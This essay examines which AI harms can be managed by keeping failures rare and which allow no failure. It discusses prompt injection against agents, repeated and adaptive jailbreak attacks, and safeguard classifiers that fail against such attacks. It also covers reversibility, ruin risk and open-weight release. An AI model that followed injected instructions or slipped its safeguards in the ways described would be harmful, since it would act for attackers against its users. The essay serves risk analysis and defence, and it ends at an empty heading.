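# Which AI harms can be managed by keeping failures rare, and which allow no failure at all

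## What is the difference between keeping failures rare and ruling them out?

Statistical mitigation makes a failure less frequent without ruling it out, as a filter does when it catches 99 of every 100 junk emails. A worst-case guarantee is an argument that a failure cannot happen, or has a negligible chance of happening, for any input or attacker within stated assumptions. The difference matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers mostly rely on statistical mitigation to protect their models, while users now give those models work in which some mistakes are briefly annoying and others cannot be undone.

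Programmers can defend a database in either way. Many websites take what a visitor types into a form and pass it to a database inside a command written in a language called SQL. If the site pastes the text straight into the command, a visitor can type something that the database will execute, and may end up reading or changing every record. This attack is called SQL injection. A good filter for suspicious text would catch most attempts, but the accepted cure is the parameterised query, which keeps the command and the visitor's text apart. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the database engine can then never interpret the text as an instruction, whatever the text is. Programmers therefore don't have to guess what attackers will type. The guarantee covers only queries written this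 way, and doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password.

David C warns programmers that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no such fix. A language model works by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The developer's instructions and a stranger's document reach it as one run of text, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Developers can train models to resist such text, mark which passages are data, or screen for attacks, and each measure makes a successful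 attack less likely. David C doubts that any of them will remove the vulnerability as parameterised queries did. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

An injected instruction does more damage when the model can act on it. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views web pages in the user's browser and clicks and types as the user would. An attacker could hide instructions on one of those pages for the agent to forward the user's emails or drain a bank account.

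In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts the model in a way that gets past its safeguards, for instance to obtain instructions for building a weapon. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers measure resistance to these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given test. A common defence is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that judges requests, answers or actions and blocks those it rates as harmful. Because the classifier can make mistakes, this is statistical mitigation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) contrasts such classifiers with a structural approach, in which an interpreter outside the model controls where data may flow. An injected instruction can fool the model as easily as before, but the interpreter guarantees that data cannot go anywhere the rules forbid.

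Developers usually combine several protections, hoping that one will hold where another fails. Two independent layers that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000. This calculation is wrong if a single cause can defeat several layers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. To show that the combined protections are sufficient, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers or regulators can base deployment decisions on a safety case.

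### The spam filter

Statistical mitigation works well against junk mail. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described a filter simple enough to explain almost in full.

Graham started with about 4,000 spams and about 4,000 legitimate messages. For every word, and for scraps of code and address lines as well, his program counted the occurrences in each collection. If a word occurs *b* times in the *B* spams and *g* times in the *G* legitimate messages, its spam probability is

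P = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G),

which the program keeps between 0.01 and 0.99. The program skips words it has seen only a few times. The 2 is a deliberate thumb on the scale in favour of letting mail through.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies those probabilities together, does the same with one minus each probability, and divides the first product by the sum of the two. Two words at 0.97 and 0.99 alone would give 0.9997. Anything above 0.9 counts as spam. Most messages score near 0 or 1, but the procedure doesn't rule out misses. One spam, in which "madam" (0.99) raised the score and "shortest" (0.05) lowered it, barely passed the threshold at 0.9027. Another got through because it happened to be full of the programming terms common in Graham's ordinary mail.

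Graham's spam filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spams in his own mail and blocked no legitimate messages. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that an improved version missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. In August 2003, the filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, according to *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003), although spammers had begun writing messages specifically to beat such filters.

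People put up with the misses because deleting a message takes about a second. At 5 misses in 1,000, someone who receives 100 spams a day sees one every other day. Deleting it can also improve the filter. Graham proposed a separate delete button for spam. The filter adds whatever the user deletes with that button to its spam collection and updates its counts, so the next message like it scores higher. If spammers respell a word to dodge the filter, the odd spelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary one. In Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, a user of another filter of this type recorded 95% accuracy within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. Engineers care about this correction time, which is the time between a failure and the fix that stops it from recurring. For spam it is short, so little harm builds up in the meantime.

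The same filter can put a real email in the spam folder, which Graham judged about ten times as bad for most users as letting a spam into the inbox. He also saw that better filters make this problem worse, because people stop checking the spam folder. A job offer that nobody reads in time may be gone for good. This is why the formula includes the 2, which lets more spam through so that fewer real emails are lost.

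### Undoing the harm and retrying the attack

Whether people can tolerate a low rate of failure depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the harm and whether an attacker can try again.

Harm is reversible if someone can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can fully undo it but someone can make up for it to a degree the victim accepts, as an insurer may do after a kitchen fire. An unrecoverable failure is a single failure after which the person, institution or society concerned cannot return to an acceptable state. There are grades in between. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the Claude developer's coding agent, rates harm from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (something like leaking a company's entire source code).

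Adversarial repeatability is how easily an attacker can try again, choose new inputs, and reuse or share what worked. Easy retries most help an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, each with a familiar case.

| | No attacker is retrying | An attacker can retry |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo the harm** | A transcription error | Spam |
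| **Nobody can undo the harm** | An accidental deletion without backup | A stolen secret |

Software that transcribes a meeting will sometimes mishear a name. A low error rate is enough here, because anyone with the recording can correct the text and nobody gains by making the software mishear again. A low error rate is also enough for a spam filter, even though spammers keep trying to get past it. A few messages in every thousand get through, and the recipient deletes them.

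No one is trying to cause an accidental deletion, so if one cleanup in 10,000 wipes the wrong folder, that rate will stay roughly the same as long as people keep working the same way. But if the folder was the only copy, its owner loses everything in it, however many other cleanups went well. The remedy often lies outside the thing that failed. A backup, for example, makes the deletion recoverable without making it less frequent.

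Someone trying to steal a company's unpublished designs or a patient's medical file can keep trying different methods until one works. The owner can improve security afterwards, but can't make the thief forget the secret or recover every copy. The same method may also work on other victims. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes often about prompt injection, put the security engineer's view in 2025: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade." That rate would be respectable for a spam filter, but an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

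### From a failure rate to the chance of a failure

Some arithmetic shows why a rate that sounds low may not be. Suppose each try fails with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single try goes well with probability 1 − p, and *n* tries all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

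If each try has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 tries and 99.3% after 500. To keep that chance to 1% over 500 tries, the failure rate per try would have to be about one in 50,000.

For harms that people can undo, the expected number of failures is a more useful figure. If each of *n* tries fails with probability *p*, the average number of failures is *n* × *p*. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation for AI models in wide use. A million requests produce about 10,000 failures at a failure rate of 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Two models with similar scores on a short test can differ by that much. A company that can fix each failure for a few pence will budget for the total. If a single failure is unrecoverable, the total hardly matters, and the company has to consider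 the chance of even one failure.

Real attacks roughly follow the same pattern. Prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. If the attempts were independent, each one would succeed only 6.7% of the time, but fifty attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Independence is a simplification, because an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a trick that the defence reliably blocks will do worse.

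### What a clean test record is worth

The formula can also be used in reverse, to bound the failure rate from test results. A system that passes *n* independent tests without a failure may still fail occasionally. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the *p* at which it would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate may still be as high as 1%. Pushing the bound below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

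Medical researchers have used the rule of three since at least the 1970s for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* presents the rule with a warning that "zero events detected" does not entitle anyone to conclude that a treatment is harmless. The same reasoning has also been used in AI evaluation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms over 20 components and calculates an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate (the rule of three gives 15%). It adds that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of component that the test did not include.

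Graham's filter shows why that condition matters. When it had stopped none of about 4,000 legitimate messages, the rule of three would have put its rate of wrongly stopped messages below 0.075%. By January 2003 it had stopped five of about 7,740. All five must have come after the first 4,000, so the later rate was about 0.13%. Luck may account for some of the increase, since the numbers are so small, but both the filter and the mail had changed since the first count. Graham had made the filter sensitive to capital letters, and it then stopped an innocent message from Egypt written entirely in capitals. Two companies whose newsletters he received had switched to commercial bulk senders, and their mail now looked like spam.

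A larger change can void a bound. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested language models that classify network traffic. Its method returns a set of possible labels that should omit the correct one at most 10% of the time. When the traffic came from a different source than the tuning data, the sets omitted the correct label for all 2,000 samples in each of 12 tests. This happened even though two of the models still ranked the correct label first in 77 to 78% of cases after one such change of source. The guarantee had depended on the new data resembling the old. Nearly all the sets came back empty, which at least gave a visible warning.

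The assumption that the trials are independent also needs checking. Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode", in which a safeguard classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in this mode. Dividing 3 by 720 gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a defence that stops a scenario once tends to stop it every time, the repeats add little evidence, and counting only the scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. Either figure applies only to attacks like those tested, and Anthropic wrote that the classifier "does not eliminate risk". Within three weeks of the announcement, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of a different kind of attack that got past auto mode in 80%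 of tries.

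## Which harms can be undone, and for whom?

Even a well-measured failure rate doesn't show how much harm each failure does or whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an AI system at a benefits office wrongly stops a payment of £400, and an official corrects the decision a month later. A claimant with savings gets the money back and is almost exactly where they were before. Another claimant has missed the rent and lost their flat, and repaying the £400 doesn't return them to where they were.

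The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing what AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Assessors estimate how far people could get back to "their pre-impact situation or equivalent", and how much effort that would take. These estimates vary with a person's age, position in society and circumstances. A harm that someone could have reversed in the first week may be permanent by the tenth, so correcting failures quickly can make them less serious as well as less frequent.

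Whether money can make up for a harm also depends on the victim. After a leak of medical records, some patients would accept a payment, but no amount would be enough for others.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven categories of harm by how hard they are to reverse. Ecological harm is ranked hardest, because extinct species don't return, and financial harm easiest, because restitution, insurance or a new job can repair most of it. The ranking is a rough guide at best, because it places physical and medical harm third, behind damage to infrastructure, and groups deaths with injuries that heal.

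Khan and Prithula also compare how much reversibility matters in different ethical theories. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, a reversible harm weighs much less than a permanent one. In duty-based and rights-based ethics, reversibility makes little difference. Police who arrest the wrong person because of a face-recognition error have violated that person's rights, even if they apologise and release them within the hour. Reversibility helps determine how much protection a harm calls for, but inflicting a reversible harm can still be wrong.

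### Who absorbs the loss

About 1,600 people die on Great Britain's roads each year, according to government figures. Each death is permanent for the victim, even if the family is compensated. The country still allows driving and tries to reduce the number of deaths, while its hospitals, courts, insurers and employers keep operating.

This is possible because the losses are small relative to the population, at about one person in 41,000 a year, and don't arrive together. If the deaths are independent, chance alone will rarely move the yearly total by more than about 80, so hospitals and insurers can plan for it. In a common-cause failure, the losses would arrive together. For example, one faulty software update to a large driverless fleet could cause many crashes on the same morning, even if the fleet's average record were better than that of human drivers.

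Larger bodies can absorb the losses of smaller ones, as institutions do for individuals and societies do for institutions. When a bank collapses, a deposit insurance scheme repays its customers up to a limit, and other banks take over the business. The bank and its shareholders don't recover, but the economy suffers only a brief setback. If a society loses its ability to govern or feed itself, however, there may be no larger body to pay compensation or rebuild what is gone. The same event can therefore be part of a tolerable failure rate at one level and a permanent loss at another, so anyone who calls a harm recoverable has to say for whom.

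### How existing schemes grade reversibility

Engineers and lawyers already grade harms in this way. Under the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a table converts the pair into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The worst severity category, Catastrophic, covers a death, permanent total disability, "irreversible significant environmental impact" or a loss of at least $10 million. Significant but reversible environmental damage falls into the next category, Critical.

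The first five probability levels run from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic accident still counts as a Medium risk at that level. The risk comes off the scale only at a sixth level, Eliminated, which engineers may use only if the accident can no longer happen. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never justify an Eliminated rating. In the terms used here, the first five levels describe statistical mitigation, and the sixth requires something like a worst-case guarantee.

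However, the top category, Catastrophic, has no upper limit, so it includes one death, the destruction of a city, and a $10 million loss that an insurer could cover. The standard also defines a mishap as "unintentional" harm, which excludes deliberate attacks. This matters for the probability levels because an attacker can search for the one input in a million that makes a system fail.

The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights put the victim first. Shift's *Pillar 2*, which reproduces the official commentary, explains that companies should judge severity by "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is the gravity of the harm and scope is the number of people affected. Severity doesn't depend on probability, so a company can't call an irremediable harm mild because it is rare. A severe impact calls for corresponding measures whatever the company's size.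 But the three criteria don't set a threshold at which a harm becomes irremediable, or distinguish an accident from a repeatable attack.

*Article 7* of the EU AI Act sets out how the European Commission may add new uses to one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems. The rules for that list take effect on 2 December 2027. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical means available. Lawmakers then added that an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This stops a company from arguing that a wrongly refused visa does no harm because the applicant can appeal. It also means the criterion does little to distinguish between uses, since the Commission can only add those that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. None of the eleven criteria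 mentions attackers, which the Act covers in separate cybersecurity requirements.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, covers both attackers and harms that are hard to reverse. One appendix lists features that make a risk more serious. One feature is "Difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers permanent changes and those that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. Another is that a few people can cause disproportionate harm. A separate list of risk sources includes the number and motivation of malicious actors, the theft of a model and the removal of its safeguards. Developers have to connect reversibility and attackers themselves, and they also write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

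According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, developers have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Yet a fast warning may do more good after a breach, because attackers can use the same method on another victim before the warning arrives.

The Council of Europe guide comes closest to covering both questions. Its assessors rate each harm by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and separately consider what motives and opportunities the system gives malicious actors. They then choose among four responses, in order of preference: avoid the harm, mitigate it, restore the victim, or compensate the victim. But the guide defines reversibility in terms of restoring the people affected, which fits a wrongly refused benefit better than a court system's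 loss of public trust. The guide isn't binding, and users decide how to combine the ratings.

### Why a small risk of ruin doesn't stay small

A multiplication of severity by probability works badly for a harm that ends everything. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a process that enters it can never leave. In the simplest case, an institution survives each year with probability 1 − p and collapses for good with probability p. The chance that it still exists after T years is

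(1 − p)ᵀ.

An institution's chance of surviving a constant yearly risk follows the same formula as the chance of a run of tries without a failure. But a spam filter can be working again the day after it fails, while an institution that collapses is gone for good. At a risk of 1% a year, an institution has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. Cutting the risk to 0.1% a year raises the chance of lasting a century to 90%, but under any constant risk the chance of survival still falls towards zero as the centuries pass.

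To have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the institution has to keep reducing its risk of collapse. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and the institution cuts it by a fiftieth each year. The yearly risks then never add up to more than 0.5, and the chance of never collapsing is about 61%.

Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, does not distinguish between repeated losses and ruin. Suppose one hazard costs an institution 1% of its assets every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of taking everything. Both have the same expected annual loss. If the institution earns 5% a year, it can absorb the losses from the first hazard indefinitely, but the second has a 63% chance of destroying it within a century.

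The average can still look excellent. If the institution's assets grow by 5% in each year that it survives the second hazard, their expected value after 100 years is 48 times their starting value. In 63% of cases nothing is left, and in the other 37% the assets have grown about 130-fold. An investor with small stakes in a thousand such institutions, with independent risks, will get something near the average, but each institution gets only its own result. On the roads, the country is like the investor and each driver is like a single institution.

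Economists can partly repair the calculation by counting all the future years that a collapse would wipe out, and by giving a loss more weight the closer it comes to everything. On a logarithmic scale of value, which is a common choice, losing everything is infinitely bad, so no gain could justify any chance of it. That is too strict for most purposes, because people accept a tiny risk of death whenever they drive to a restaurant for dinner.

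### The ruin argument and the objection to it

Nassim Taleb, who writes on probability and risk, and four co-authors based a policy on this mathematics in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They distinguish harm that stays local from harm that can spread through a connected system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. If an action might bring irreversible ruin on everyone, they would forbid it until its proponents have shown that it is safe.

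Taleb and his co-authors argue that people who take a small risk of ruin and survive tend to take it again, and over enough rounds the total risk approaches certainty. No finite benefit can make up for ruin, because ruin also removes every later benefit. Where rare extreme events cause most of the damage, a good record offers little comfort, because people would also see a long quiet period before a disaster. The group put genetically modified crops in the ruin category because altered genes can spread across the world's ecosystems. They did not automatically put nuclear power there, because they thought its accidents stay more local.

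The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already made the main objection to strict precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work. A rule that forbids every step that might do serious harm will often forbid refusing to take the step as well. For example, a regulator who blocks a new drug may prevent deaths from side effects but cause deaths from the disease. Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

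Taleb and his co-authors avoid much of this problem by applying the rule only to ruin. The drug regulator can then weigh lives against lives, since neither choice threatens everyone. But their version has the same problem if doing nothing could also end in ruin. Suppose a society runs a 0.2% risk of collapse each year from pandemics. A new technology would halve that risk, but introducing it carries a one-off 1% risk of collapse. The technology would raise the society's chance of lasting a century from 82% to 90%, and the lower annual risk would make up for the initial risk after about ten years. If collapse counts as infinitely bad, both options are infinitely bad and the rule can't choose between them, even though comparing the probabilities favors the technology.

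The figures in this example are invented, and a defender of precaution could fairly reply that in a real dispute nobody knows such numbers even to within a factor of ten. That reply is especially fair when the people supplying the estimates also want to sell the technology. The ruin argument seems strongest against risks people take repeatedly for benefits they could get more safely, and it is much weaker against a single risk that would remove a larger one.

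European institutions have adopted a milder form of precaution. Developers who sign the European Commission's code recognise the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but the only stated consequence is that they should consider trends in research and adoption when they look for risks. In its guide, the Council of Europe asks assessors to include the "opportunity costs of not proceeding", which directly addresses Sunstein's objection.

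### What it is worth to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, shows how to value keeping a choice open without treating ruin as infinitely bad. It considers a developer deciding whether to build on wild land. The developer can wait and still build later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. If people expect to learn more about the land's value in the meantime, waiting has extra value, even to a planner who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

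The same reasoning applies to a company that could publish an AI model for anyone to download. Suppose publishing this year rather than next brings a benefit of 10. In the second year, there is an 80% chance that misuse turns out to be minor, in which case a published model brings a benefit of 20, and a 20% chance that misuse turns out to be serious and causes a harm of 60. The company can find out which by first offering the model on its own servers for a year.

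| | First year | Second year, minor misuse (80%) | Second year, serious misuse (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish now** | 10 | 20 | −60 | 14 |
| **Wait, then publish whatever happens** | 0 | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| **Wait, then publish only if misuse is minor** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

A planner who forgets that the company will learn something compares only the first two rows and publishes now. The third row shows that waiting is better. Being able to decide after learning is worth 16 − 4 = 12.

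This argument doesn't always favour delay. If the first-year benefit were 13 instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 17, more than waiting. In this example, the company should wait only if the benefit it gives up is less than the expected harm it could avoid, which is 20% of 60, or 12. Waiting also helps only if the company learns something during the year. If criminals would hold back until they could run the model privately, a year on the company's servers might reveal little. And if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, waiting gives the company much less control over whether the harm occurs.

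### A release that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. If a company keeps them on its own servers, it can ban a user, add a safeguard classifier or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, and the company has none of these powers over the copies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. According to Forkast, people can copy its 1.4 terabytes of weights to other sites, run the model on machines with no internet connection and quickly remove its safeguards.

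Kimi K3 had few safeguards against hacking to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, in which the model showed no resistance to helping develop attacks on software. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a long simulated intrusion into a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the earlier open-weight leader and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

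Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces it as the company's most capable open-weight model, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the curbs as a response to growing fears of AI-assisted hacking. Removing the material has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a little further training can undo refusals, whereas someone who wants the missing knowledge back has to find the material and train the model on it.

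Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal offset about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in. If a later test shows that the remaining ability is more dangerous than Moonshot thought, the company can't reduce that ability in copies others have downloaded.

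An irreversible release of a model's weights doesn't have to cause irreversible harm. A hacking model loses some of its value to attackers as defenders fix the weaknesses it can find, and defenders can use the same model to look for them. They couldn't counter instructions for a biological weapon in the same way, because they can't update human bodies as they update software. Open weights also let researchers study a model closely and let hospitals run it without sending patient data to another company, and these benefits are as hard to withdraw as the risks. A company that keeps a model on its own servers could still have the weights stolen, which would be as irreversible as releasing them.

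### When small harms stop healing

A permanent loss can build up from steps that are each reversible. Khan and Prithula note that some harms are minor individually but become severe when a system repeats them across a population, and that harms can reinforce one another. In its guide, the Council of Europe asks assessors to look for such cumulative effects, including those that arise when several systems do similar work. An applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in the industry uses the same software, it may reject the applicant everywhere, and the applicant may have to give up the profession.

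The speed of repair matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose the benefits office's system wrongly stops 100 payments a day, and every claimant appeals. If staff can correct 110 decisions a day, each claimant gets the money back quickly. If they can correct only 90, the queue grows by 10 a day. After a year of 250 working days, 2,500 people are waiting, and a new appeal takes about 28 working days. That is more than a month, long enough for the claimant without savings to lose the flat. After three years, a new appeal takes about 83 working days, even though the system is no less accurate and each error would still be easy to correct if staff got to it in time.

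Meanwhile, the office can lose the ability to decide claims without the system. While the system seems to work, managers have little reason to keep caseworkers who can decide claims by hand, and they let a few go each year. At first they could hire the same people back within weeks. After ten years, most of those people have retired or found other work, and few of the remaining staff have ever decided a claim without the system. If the managers then want to switch it off, they will have to train new staff from old manuals while claims keep arriving.

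## Why does a low failure rate not hold against an attacker who can retry?

The benefits office also has to deal with fraud. Suppose its software approves 1% of false claims. That rate applies to false claims picked at random, but a fraudster can choose which ones to submit.

A fraudster can keep submitting claims until one is approved. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being approved, the first approval takes 100 claims on average, and the chance of at least one approval passes 50% at the 69th claim.

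The fraudster can also choose what to submit. An average failure rate of 1% may mean that every false claim has a 1% chance of getting through, or that one unusual kind, making up 1% of the test set, gets through every time. Random sampling gives 1% in both cases, but in the second, a fraudster who works out which kind gets through will succeed on the first try.

A fraudster who finds a false claim that works can reuse it. If 1,000 offices run the same software, which wrongly approves 1% of false claims, and each receives one random false claim, about ten will pay. But all 1,000 will pay if each receives a copy of a claim that always works. The fraudster can also sell the method to people who could never have found it themselves.

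| | What the fraudster does | What becomes of the 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **One random try** | Submits any false claim | 1% chance of success |
| **Repetition** | Submits 100 false claims | 63% chance of at least one success |
| **Selection** | Submits the kind that always passes | Success at the first try |
| **Reuse** | Sends a working claim to 1,000 offices | 1,000 payments instead of about 10 |

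AI models are especially vulnerable to reused attacks because thousands of customers run the same model. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for AI agents, which an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If the attack works, it takes over every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. Reuse is less reliable in practice, because models pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that succeeds once can fail the next time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that a jailbreak that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. At that rate, a thousand inboxes would yield about 200 successes, still 20 times as many as a thousand random tries with a 1% success rate.

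### When the tries are not independent

The 63% in the table assumes that every target is equally hard to break. Suppose instead that an attacker has several targets, such as different harmful requests, and that target *i* gives way with probability pᵢ on each try. The expected share of targets broken within *N* tries is the average, over all targets, of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

If every target has a 1% chance of breaking per try, 100 tries at each will break about 63% of them. If a tenth of the targets have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries at each will break nearly all of the weak tenth and none of the others, for a total of about 10%. When targets differ in difficulty, repeated tries always break fewer of them than if every target had the same average chance, as long as the attacker doesn't learn between tries.

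Hughes and colleagues measured this growth over thousands of tries. They took 159 harmful requests and sent each one repeatedly, with small random changes to its form, until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked each one once in its plain form, 41% within 100 varied tries, and 78% within 10,000. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, 500 varied tries got harmful answers to 56% of the requests, about 22 times as many as asking 500 times in the same words. Running the attack with 100 tries on GPT-4o cost $9.

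The results roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ,

where ASR is the attack success rate, *N* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this means that every tenfold increase in tries roughly takes the square root of the success rate. Starting from 41% at 100 tries, that gives 64% at 1,000 and 80% at 10,000, close to the measured 78%.

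The power law now looks like an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, explains the smooth curve as a mixture of easy and hard prompts. The attacker succeeds on the easy ones first, then uses more and more tries on the hard ones. In Biroli's model the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries, so someone who fits it to a short test will underestimate how often a patient attacker will succeed. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models they eventually broke most often. Biroli tested the idea only on small open models, but there a curve fitted to at most 100 variations per prompt predicted the results for 10,000.

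A defence that stops almost every try can therefore still do poorly against an attacker who retries. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, attacked two defences of the same small model, with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful behaviours. The first defence, which instructs the model to judge each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of tries. The second, a separate safeguard classifier, stopped 95.6%. The second let through about 22 times as many tries as the first, yet the attacker obtained 10 of the 100 behaviours from it and 12 from the first.

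The reversal occurred because the first defence's failures were spread more thinly across behaviours. It let through about 20 of 10,000 tries, across 12 behaviours. The second let through about 440, all within the same 10 behaviours. With numbers this small, the difference between 12 and 10 may be luck, but the first defence clearly had no 22-fold advantage.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the first defence to the model writing a new verdict with each answer. An attacker who keeps resubmitting the same text can get a different verdict each time, and eventually a lenient one. A separate classifier with no randomness always gives the same text the same verdict. The researchers also found an error in their early runs, where they had switched off the model's randomness, so 100 tries were effectively one try and the repeats added no information.

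### Attackers who study the defence

Random changes are a cruder way to search than the methods an adaptive attacker uses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. The attackers repeatedly proposed attempts, scored the results and built the next attempts from the best ones. Some attackers were computer programs, and others were people, including more than 500 who took part in an online competition.

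The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model on known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The defences were unchanged between the tests.

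One of the defences depended on a hidden check. Secrecy helped a little, as an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the check and 95% of the time when it had full knowledge of it. Of four safeguard classifiers, three failed against more than 90% of attacks and the fourth against 71%. Nasr and colleagues still call such classifiers "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

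The tests deliberately favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and against the classifiers they could see how confident the classifier was each time, which a real company would hide. The tests also took the defences one at a time, whereas a large developer runs several at once. The 95% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 95% of attacks on a real product would work, but it does show that the original 1% depended more on the old list of attacks than on the strength of the defence.

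In one comparison on a selection of scenarios, human attackers collectively broke all of them, while automated search broke 69%. OpenAI has since reported the opposite result with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such attacks. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful prompt injection in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. The two comparisons used different targets and different people, so they don't establish a trend. But skilled human attackers are scarce, whereas a developer, or an attacker with a similar model, can run an automated search continuously.

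### One try and many tries in the 2026 system cards

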